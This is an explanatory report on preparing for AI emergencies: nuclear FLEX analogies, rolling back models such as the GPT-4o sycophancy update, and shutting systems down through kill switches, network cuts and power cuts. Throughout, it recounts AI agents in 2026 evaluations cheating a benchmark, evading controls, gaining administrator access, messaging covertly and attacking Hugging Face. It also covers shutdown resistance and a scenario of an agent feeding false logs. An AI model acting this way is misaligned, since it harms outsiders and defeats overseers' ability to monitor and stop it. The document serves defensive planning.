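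Gruetzemacher covers much of the fourth function. He wants responders to remove the threat before they lift containment, because otherwise the danger returns. He also wants them to restart systems in a "safe mode" for checks. Societies should, in his view, prepare for the damage that containment would do, since officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect food and medicine supplies to survive it. Much smaller shutdowns can also cut off more people than intended. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality on that scale, so in effect it had to shut the models down worldwide.

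These functions can conflict. Switching off a machine may erase evidence in its memory, and disconnecting it may cut off monitoring. Reactor operators handle such conflicts by checking their safety functions in a fixed order. For AI, a sensible order would be to stop ongoing harm to outsiders, then preserve evidence, then restore normal service, except where lives depend on that service. An engineer can sometimes avoid the conflict by isolating a machine and copying its memory before turning it off.

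### FLEX features and their AI counterparts

The pairings in this table are also inferences, drawn from the job that each part of FLEX does.

| FLEX feature | AI counterpart | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Installed equipment for the first hours | Automatic pauses and blocks | They must act before anyone knows the cause |
| Portable power | Control channels independent of the system's own network and accounts | The AI system cannot use or disable them |
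| Standard connections | Common interfaces for shutdown and for revoking credentials | Authorised responders can use them on any developer's systems |
| Shared depots | Pooled responders and computing power | Few developers need them at once |
| Spare sets of equipment | Fallback models | The fallback does not have the same fault |

An independent control channel matters because, without one, an order to stop may have to travel through the affected equipment. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. A stop command that depended on that cluster's administration tools might not have worked.

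A partial version of the standard connection is already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That range of options is useful, but this is one company's product, whereas a FLEX pump from Memphis fits a plant in Kansas. A common interface would also be an attractive target, because anyone who broke into it could shut down many systems at once.

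As an AI counterpart to the depots, Chatham House suggests rapid-response teams shared among allied countries and based in the international network of AI safety institutes. The teams would also need equipment. Hugging Face reported that commercial AI models refused to process some of the evidence from the July attack, so its engineers ran an open-weight model on their own machines. A shared depot could keep such models ready, along with enough computing power to run them and agreements about who may use them.

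Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend that developers keep spares of another kind, namely alternative training methods. If models began to resist shutdown, developers could then switch to a method less likely to produce that behaviour. Switching methods would be far too slow for the first day of an emergency, but it could matter a great deal to the developer's response in the following months.

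### Reactor physics and the variety of AI harms

A reactor's safety functions follow from physics, so they are the same no matter what starts an accident. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) notes that reactor accidents also tend to follow a standard course, from a melted core to a release of radioactive material, while AI systems can fail in many more ways.

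The four AI functions offer less protection than the nuclear ones because they act on the AI system, not on the harm. If a model has already given someone working instructions for a biological weapon, stopping the model won't prevent that person from using them, so health services need their own plan. If a chatbot has slowly worsened its users' mental health, its operator can withdraw it, but the users still need help, and some may be distressed to lose it.

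### Systems that look for a way around

Unlike a flood, which does not seek out a nuclear plant's backup generator, the agents in OpenAI's evaluations seemed to look for ways around the company's defenses. Soon after OpenAI rebuilt its package service, they found another route to the internet. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours.

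Large numbers of agents make this harder to defend against. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

A nuclear plant can protect its spare generator by storing it above the highest likely flood, but an AI developer has to protect its emergency controls against agents that may be testing them for weaknesses. If the agents share a message board, one that gets past a control can tell the others how.

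Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into accidental and adversarial cases. For accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that trip early and reset easily, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use in a crash or the SCRAM that shuts down a reactor. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected, just as the control rods in many reactors drop into the core when their magnets lose power. For an AI system that is working against people, he draws on Cold War nuclear strategy rather than reactor safety and recommends steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in place until checks confirm that it has worked.

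Responders need to know which of these cases they face before they restart a system, but they can stop it without a diagnosis, so function-based response still works for the shutdown. This helps because July's agents would have been hard to classify. They evaded controls, but mostly to pass a test rather than to escape their operators.

### Copies that fail together

A nuclear plant can buy its spare pump from a different manufacturer, but an AI developer may run thousands of copies of one model and use a closely related model as the monitor or the fallback. *Defense in Depth*, an online note on the nuclear principle of that name, compares agents that share a base model to safety systems built from identical equipment by one manufacturer.

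Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that the methods share many but not all of their weaknesses. In the extreme case where ten safeguards always fail together, having all ten gives no more protection than having one.

In a more concrete example, Axios reports that Anthropic's monitor, tested ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. The other 12 were each caught at least once, so the monitor succeeded in at least 92 of 400 tries, or 23%. If each try had an independent 23% chance of success, the monitor would have missed only about three attacks all ten times (40 × 0.77¹⁰), not 20. With a higher success rate, the expected number would be even lower. The monitor tended to miss the same attacks each time, so running it again helped much less than a different kind of check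 might have.

However, copies do not behave identically. Many agents on the July message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI quotes some that refused because they thought it was wrong. This variation offers little protection, since more than enough agents joined to carry out the attack. A fallback is safer if it is a model from a different family or simple software that does less.

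### What remains after a stop

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, but engineers can calculate how fast its decay heat falls. An AI model does nothing more once it stops running, so shutting it down is simpler in that respect, but the effects of its earlier actions may remain. In July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained access to production credentials, according to Axios.

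This kind of danger doesn't fade at a known rate. A stolen password works until somebody cancels it. A hidden copy of a model could start up again and make more copies. Broken services may stay broken, or get worse as other systems that depend on them fail. AI responders therefore need an inventory of the credentials, code, copies and services that the system touched, whereas FLEX crews mostly do without one. Responders can compile this inventory only if the records survive, which is another reason to protect records from the start.

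### A plan that goes out of date

Wolf Creek took more than four years to complete its FLEX work. The delay left the plant less protected, but the reactor changed little during that time. AI changes faster. Ee and colleagues point out that the leading AI system in 2016 was AlphaGo, which played a board game, and that by 2023 policy debates were mostly about large language models, whose basic design dates from 2017.

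An emergency plan written around one model could be obsolete within months. Developers can reduce this problem by basing their controls on things that change more slowly, such as data centres, networks, user accounts and credentials. They would still have to repeat their drills when a much more capable model arrived, because it might defeat controls that had worked on its predecessor.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

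Supporters of the comparison mostly want AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's practices. In Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, former OpenAI employee David Robinson says the AI industry must imitate the layers of safeguards in aviation or nuclear power. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the scale of a possible catastrophe and the need to settle liability in advance.

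Critics doubt that AI and nuclear technology are similar enough for lessons to carry over. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and collects the objections. Critics object that AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, is developed largely by private companies, and is advancing quickly in uncertain directions. Experts also disagree about AI's risks, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about those of nuclear weapons.

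Much of this argument concerns bombs, treaties and international inspectors. Hatz sorts the works into four groups, and only one, which is fairly new, deals with safety regulation inside a country. *Catastrophic Liability* uses the same distinction to answer Kapoor, who objected that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical limits and discrete disasters, and that none of these apply to AI. Its reply is that its lessons come from civilian power plants.

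That reply does not answer the objections of Ee and colleagues, because those are about power plants. Reactors come in a few well-known designs. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but software failures are harder to predict because they come from the system as a whole. A reactor can also return to a safe state. Ee and colleagues would keep three nuclear principles (safeguards should be independent, differ in design and have backups) but advise against copying the specific measures.

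The same division works well for FLEX. Planning by function carries over to AI, as does keeping some equipment where the original failure cannot reach it. The N+1 rule does not carry over in its simple form, because an extra copy of a faulty model has the same fault and cannot serve as a spare. Failure rates from routine tests are also a poor guide if the system may behave differently in an emergency. Hatz defends the comparison on related grounds, arguing that it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

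Disagreement about risks is a weaker objection to preparing emergency response than it is to treaties, because people can disagree about which risks are most likely and still want the same response capabilities. For example, people who disagree about whether AI is more likely to help terrorists or to escape its developers can still agree that somebody should be able to cancel a stolen credential at any hour.

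### What other emergency fields offer

Cybersecurity fits AI better than nuclear safety does when an opponent adapts, and Ee and colleagues recommend it as the main model. Defenders face about 20,000 newly disclosed software flaws a year, too many to plan for individually, so they combine lists of known attack methods with a functional approach. That approach covers work such as access control and monitoring, which helps even against threats nobody has seen.

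In cybersecurity, though, a function is usually a category of work, whereas at a reactor it is a condition that staff can measure, such as whether the core is cool. A company could carry out every category of work and still not know whether it could stop its own model within an hour. Ee and colleagues accept that the functional approach makes it hard to judge how well an organisation has covered its threats. Ordinary security repairs can also leave the agents behind a breach untouched, as OpenAI's did in early July.

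Pandemic planning has more to offer than nuclear planning when the threat can copy itself. Health officials can isolate patients before a laboratory has identified the germ, then trace their contacts to find out how far it has spread. Contact tracing resembles the search for leftover copies and credentials more closely than anything in FLEX does. Wasil and colleagues describe a standing White House office that watches for biological threats, checks that plans exist and coordinates government agencies, and they propose a comparable unit for AI emergencies. But epidemics usually take days or weeks to spread, while the July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than a day. Unlike germs, AI agents might also read the response plan.

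Counter-terrorism planners assume an opponent who hides, studies the defences and chooses when to attack. They rely heavily on early warnings from people close to a plot. For AI, those people are mostly the developers' employees, and Wasil and colleagues recommend that government officials interview them regularly and run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also recommend permanent inspectors inside AI companies, an idea borrowed from nuclear plants. A hotline would be useful for failures that cross no technical threshold, because an engineer may notice something that no monitor was set to detect, but it would help less with a failure that begins and ends overnight.

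Chatham House also finds a model in diplomacy. The United States led work on an agreement to phase down a group of greenhouse gases, and the draft was ready years before governments adopted it at Kigali in 2016. AI companies and governments could also draft agreements in advance, for example on when a cloud provider may cut off a developer's agents. In an emergency, they would then only have to decide whether to use them.

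## What does rolling back an AI model require?

Rollback suits failures that nobody anticipated because staff can do it before they fix or even fully understand the fault. They need an earlier version without the fault, and they must be able to run it for everyone who was using the new one.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

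OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout of a GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began returning all GPT-4o traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was complete about five days after the rollout began.

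The update did well in automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. Like the accidents Perrow studied, this failure probably came from several causes combined. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

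### From the faulty version to a safe one

Staff have to work out which versions have the fault, then choose an earlier one and confirm that it is clean. If they have saved 64 checkpoints from a training run and the fault persists once it appears, they can find the first faulty checkpoint in six tests by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half the range.

No test exists for a fault that nobody anticipated, so staff must write one from examples of the incident. The test must be large enough to detect a rare fault. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a faulty version has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 test conversations without showing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 conversations.

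Next, staff redirect traffic to the old version. Their speed depends on how many spare servers they have. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers and has 100 spare. Staff load the old version onto the spare servers, move a tenth of the traffic there, reload the 100 servers this frees, and repeat. If each round takes two hours, the ten rounds take 20 hours. With 500 spare servers, staff would need only two rounds, or four hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much spare capacity it had in 2025. It attributes the 24 hours to the need to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

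Finally, staff check how the restored version behaves in real use and tell users what has changed. OpenAI admits that it communicated its update badly. It had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it, and its release notes included too little information. Failing to tell users about an update can also slow detection, because they are less likely to connect a strange answer with a change they don't know about.

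A developer could automate the decision to roll back, but the trigger has to measure the right thing. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes an experiment on robot software in which researchers planted three faults in each of four runs. The system restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught every fault in three runs and none in the fourth, where the drops were too small to trigger a rollback. A trigger based on user satisfaction might have done worse with GPT-4o, since users in the trial had liked the faulty version.

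### What must exist beforehand

Rolling back a model requires more than a saved copy of its weights. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) points out that restoring old behaviour also depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, and on the settings that control how the model selects words. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds the versions of connected tools, traffic routing and the format of any stored memory. An old version may be unable to read memories that a newer one saved in a different format.

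A model's behavior can depend as much on its prompt and surrounding software as on its weights. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's system prompt and software could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. Restoring old weights with the wrong prompt could therefore produce a combination that nobody has tested. The old version may also need newer safeguards, because attackers may have learned to bypass the ones it last ran with.

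Rolling back an agent also requires clearing its session data. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) showed that even after an agent's saved state is correctly restored to an earlier point, text from the abandoned branch can stay in the model's cache and influence its decisions.

Developers can practise rolling back a model, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure, not an informal instruction. Without testing, they may not discover that something is missing until an emergency. In an invented example from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a company has kept the old version of its CV-screening model but lacks the up-to-date metadata needed for a fast rollback.

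Staff also need lineage records, which show where each model came from. Suppose they find a fault in model B that three other models may have inherited. Model C started from B's weights. Model D started from different weights but learned from B's answers, and model E learned from text that D wrote. If the records track only weights, staff will find C but miss D and E. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working system for a small language model. One command returns to the release from which the current one was trained, and stops if there is none. Another traces any file back to its sources and forward to everything derived from it. A frontier developer would need the same for far more models and data, including experiments that researchers may have copied and forgotten.

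### When the fault is older than the last version thought safe

Rollback is hardest when a model acquired the fault long before anyone noticed it. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026 with the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, and it copied the answer. The reward it received made similar behaviour more likely later.

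OpenAI's later review found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over the training runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common but became more serious. A fault that grows like this has no clear starting point for the search through 64 checkpoints to find, so staff would have to decide how much of the behaviour they could tolerate. Going back to a different model might not have helped much either, because OpenAI found improvised communication in the training of some of its other models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had joined the attack.

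OpenAI withdrew the whole family instead. Besides shutting down its workloads, staff locked the weights by 23 July. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. They moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. This was probably the right choice given how little anyone knew about which checkpoints were safe. It was also easier than withdrawing a public product, because no customers relied on the model or needed a substitute.

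Even so, staff missed the checkpoint that turned up on 29 July. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that when staff claim recovery, they state which descendants they have repaired and tested, which they could not reach, and what remains uncertain. It also advises isolating faulty material and recording its lineage before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the rest.

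OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations on models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. It also plans to filter synthetic data (training material written by models) more strictly. Both measures should make it harder for a fault to spread to models like D and E, but only if the evaluations and filters can recognise it, so a fault that nobody has described could still get through.

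A replacement model can also use credentials and code that its predecessor left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. Changing the model would not have prevented this, so staff also have to clean the environment. After the incident, OpenAI made the return of models depend on the workload, with network and prompt restrictions, monitoring and review.

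### Correcting part of a service

Developers often have milder options than replacing a model. O'Brien and colleagues set these out in 2023, building on earlier work on deployment safety.

| What the developer limits | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block suspected abusers, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications |
| Features | Shorten the text a model can consider at once, filter its outputs, stop customers training it further |
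| Uses and tools | Forbid high-stakes uses, or cut off web browsing and other software |
| The whole model | Withdraw it from the market, switch off its computers or decommission it |

A company can roll back one setting and keep the model. In one scenario, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, which makes AI agents far more useful, including to people running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work. Google made a similarly narrow correction in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people, an example cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

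As with pauses, staff can make a narrow correction on weaker evidence than a broad one, but to make a narrow one they need some idea of where the fault lies. Limiting access to approved users works even when the developer can't identify the culprits, unless the culprits can break into approved accounts. O'Brien and colleagues also foresaw the problem OpenAI met in 2026, and their list of responses includes withdrawing earlier versions as well if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

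The 2023 list shows what developers could do, while *When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines what organisations and authorities have done, according to news reports. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three public repositories of AI incidents, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract the responses. They sorted the responses in 6,893 of the entries into 32 types. An entry can include several types, and the ranges below show the variation across the three repositories.

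| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Rollbacks fall mostly under restriction or withdrawal, a category that also includes disabled features and regional bans, so the study has no separate figure for how common they are. If a company activates a planned emergency rollback, the study also counts it under incident response and recovery. The share for restrictions may be low partly because journalists can see lawsuits, while engineers can replace a faulty version without telling anyone.

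Some of the reported corrections may also have been brief or never have happened, because the researchers counted announcements as well as completed actions. The news site CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles, and a month later was reportedly preparing to start again. The study does not measure whether any response reduced harm, so it offers no evidence that rollback works better than the alternatives.

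### Past actions, dependent customers and released weights

Like a shutdown, rollback leaves the effects of past actions in place. If someone made a rash decision on GPT-4o's advice, restoring the old version did not reverse it. An operator can sometimes make up for an agent's action, such as by refunding a mistaken payment, but nobody can recall private data once strangers have copied it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes into use and controlling them more strictly.

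Customers may also have built their own products on the version that the developer wants to withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many others depended on them. A model that has been part of hospital or energy software for a year is harder to withdraw. They recommend that customers in such fields agree on a fallback in advance, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Developers should notify these customers first. Contracts should also allow for emergency withdrawals, so that developers aren't under pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet a promise of continuous service.

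Careful customers often stay on one exact model version so that an update can't unexpectedly change how the model behaves. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this for industrial control, along with replaying a set of recorded faults whenever the version changes. It says a change is more likely to break the format of a model's answers than its reasoning. During a rollback, though, the developer may need to remove the version a customer is using. Customers who have already tested the fallback version on their recorded faults can switch much faster.

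A developer cannot roll back a model once its weights have been published or stolen. Rollback is possible when every request goes to the developer's servers, because the developer decides which version runs. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a private machine without contacting the developer. The developer of a public model can release a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but existing copies will keep working, and people who want the dangerous behaviour have good reason to keep them. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the ability to apply corrections like those of O'Brien and colleagues to models with public weights as "minimal or non-existent".

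Public weights protect users from suddenly losing a model, and they let Hugging Face analyse the July attack without relying on commercial models. But developers who release a model's weights give up rollback permanently, before anyone knows which faults the model has. O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to look for other ways to give outside researchers access.

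## What does shutting down an AI system require?

When staff have no safe version of a model to return to, they can shut the model down. Shutdown requires even less understanding of the fault than rollback, but somebody has to find the right thing to switch off. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible switches at many levels, from the chips that run a model to the networks through which it acts (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). At every level, at least one owner has the technical control to stop the model, and that owner may not be the developer.

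### Where to stop a system

The speeds and checks in this table are estimates, based on how such equipment usually works and on the incidents of summer 2026.

| Level | Who holds the switch | Speed | What else stops | How responders confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session or account | Developer, or a company reselling the model | Seconds | Other people's work on a shared account | Requests cease, and no new account shows the same behaviour |
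| Agent | The business running the agent | Seconds to minutes | A task that may be half finished | Its programs have ended and its credentials no longer work |
| Model service | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes to days | Every product built on the model | No server, including internal ones, still has the model loaded |
| Network | Data centre, cloud provider, internet carriers | Minutes for one address, much longer for many carriers | Other services on the same connection, perhaps including monitoring | Test traffic from inside cannot get out |
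| Chip or cluster | Cloud provider or data centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Other customers' work on the same machines | Power use falls across the whole cluster |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building | Someone on site sees that the machines are off |
| Power supply | Utility or grid operator | Seconds to open a breaker, far longer to get legal authority | The building, and possibly the neighbours' supply | The backup generators have stopped too |

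Each level has narrow and broad options. A network engineer can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions cause more disruption, so Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to consider how technically and politically feasible each one is.

Stopping an agent is harder than closing a chat. An agent works through a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Ending the harness prevents new actions, but a program that the agent has already launched on another machine keeps running. Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do damage. Suppose an agent moves patient records between two systems by deleting each batch from the old one before writing it to the new one. If an engineer stops the agent between those steps, the batch may be lost. Software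 teams can avoid this by making agents write the new copy before deleting the old one.

The software that manages a cluster usually restarts any job that crashes. If an engineer switches off eight chips without cancelling the job, the software may move the work to eight others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches on chips among the possible controls at data centres, along with limits on connections between chips. Because a large model constantly passes data between chips, limiting those connections would probably slow it down but not stop it.

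To disconnect an AI system from the network, responders must find and block every route out. If a site has 20 connections and responders have a 95% chance of blocking each one, they will block all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A disconnected system also keeps running, so it can act on anything it can still reach.

### Matching the stop to the incident

Before anyone orders a shutdown, Feldgoise and colleagues want responders to match what they know about the incident to the switches available:

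- Where is the incident coming from?
- Which action, or combination of actions, would halt it with the least disruption?
- Who owns that action, and how can responders reach them?
- How will responders check that it worked?

These questions are fairly easy to answer when a criminal is misusing a commercial model. The developer can filter the criminal's internet address, restrict access to the model or block the harness. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad stops at once, and responders would have to coordinate with more owners.

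In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack, but only OpenAI could stop the runs behind it. At first, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A directory of emergency contacts might have helped because Hugging Face's investigators found an OpenAI hostname in their evidence, but it would not have helped with an attack that left no such clue.

The least disruptive action is not always the best one to take first. Suppose a narrow stop costs $10,000 and has a 60% chance of working, a broad stop costs $1 million and has a 95% chance, and an incident that nobody stops does $5 million of harm. The expected cost of the narrow stop alone is about $2 million, because it often fails. The broad stop alone costs $1.25 million on average. Trying the narrow stop first and the broad one only if it fails costs about $710,000, if the delay adds $500,000 of harm:

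$10,000 + 0.4 × ($500,000 + $1,250,000) = $710,000

If the delay adds more than about $1.85 million, responders should begin with the broad stop. So starting with the small stop makes sense only when staff can quickly find out whether it has worked.

### OpenAI's tools for stopping evaluations

For its own research, OpenAI is developing tools that let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. Which of these categories responders should halt depends on where the fault is. In July, stopping the research model everywhere would have left GPT-5.6 Sol running. Stopping ExploitGym would have halted both models' runs of that benchmark, but not agents that behaved the same way in other evaluations. If the fault is in the shared environment, stopping a whole type of workload is safer.

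Staff who are paged about a severe alert can end the experiments themselves. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if they don't respond within a short time. This would address a weakness in its 30-minute rule, which works only if somebody answers. If each engineer independently misses one page in 20, three engineers will all miss the same page only once in 8,000 times. But if the paging service is down, all three will miss it. A timer that stops the run unless somebody responds would still work, as long as it doesn't depend on the paging service.

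### Automatic or human-ordered shutdown

According to Axios, OpenAI aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown is faster because it doesn't wait for a person to decide, and persuasion can't prevent it. But a false alarm also halts harmless work.

Suppose a developer receives 200 severe alerts a year, of which two are real. A person takes half an hour to decide on each alert and wrongly dismisses one real emergency in ten. The half-hour delay costs $500,000 in a real emergency, and a wrongly dismissed emergency costs $50 million. Relying on people then costs, on average,

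2 × (0.9 × $0.5 million + 0.1 × $50 million) = $10.9 million a year

An automatic stop avoids that cost but trips falsely 198 times. The automatic stop is cheaper if each false trip costs less than $10.9 million ÷ 198, or about $55,000. Interrupting one evaluation for an hour or two could well cost less than that. Shutting down a public model for all its users would cost far more, so a person should normally make that decision. But if a dismissed emergency would cost $50 billion, the threshold rises to about $50 million, and even a broad automatic stop may be worth its false trips. Nobody has a good estimate of how much such an emergency would cost or how often one would occur.

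Better triggers reduce both kinds of error. Refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic shutdown systems, and engineers often design them to trip only when two of three sensors agree. If each sensor is wrong with probability e, and the sensors err independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If e is 10% for both missed emergencies and false alarms, the two-of-three rule reduces each rate to 2.8%.

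AI monitors are difficult to make independent of one another. Anthropic's monitor tended to miss the same simulated attacks each time, so three copies voting together would have done little better than one. Axios also reports that METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's system during a three-week test attack, and that Anthropic has fixed only some of them. A better set of three might be one monitor that reads the model's reasoning, one that watches network traffic and one that tracks the use of credentials.

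A faster shutdown helps only if someone has detected the danger. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that quicker ways to shut down servers or data centres may be only a "minor palliative" if a system's power grows too fast for people to notice in time. Some models have also resisted shutdown in experiments. Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026) warns that real AI may be even harder to switch off than HAL 9000, the rogue computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

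### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that US federal and state officials could not lawfully cut power to an AI system fast enough. The study treats a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection and cancelling of credentials, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and compelled disconnection from the internet.

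The earlier steps could fail if the developer is unwilling to act or can't control the system, or if the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. They could also fail if people take too long to agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable, hostile system would try to cause all of these failures at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. A developer might be unwilling to act even if the system isn't hostile. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs.

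In the study's main scenario, a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that somebody can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to control the agent or its machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

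Colgan and colleagues chose a scenario short of a threat to civilisation, because in such a threat officials might simply override legal obstacles. In their scenario, officials would probably still worry about acting unlawfully. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts, and grid disconnection would be "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, backup power on site, and the many legal and institutional uncertainties.

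Finding the agent is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

Electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of something its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* reports that Texas has a law that lets its grid operator cut off data centres in an emergency. But lawmakers wrote it to prevent blackouts, so it may not help when the grid is working normally and the computers are the problem.

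Even a lawful order might not stop the machines. The study cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Outages in Virginia show how this can happen. In July 2024, equipment failed on a single transmission line, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators at the same time, according to Quartz (2026). The following summer, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and data centres there used backup power for several days, according to the state environment agency, cited in Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

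Batteries supply power until the generators start. *Dark Gigawatts* (occamedge) says these batteries respond in under a second, so the computers may keep running through the power cut. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts would use about 27,000 litres an hour, or 1.3 million litres in two days. Police could turn away fuel tankers, but they would still have to wait for the fuel already on site to run out.

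Cutting the power quickly also requires stopping the generators and batteries, which normally means getting the operator's cooperation or entering the building by force. A cooperative operator can switch off the servers without the utility's help, so cutting grid power adds little in that case. It is more useful as pressure on a reluctant operator, who will eventually run out of fuel.

In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave, to free up grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Data centres can evidently leave the grid on request, but only because the generators keep their machines running.

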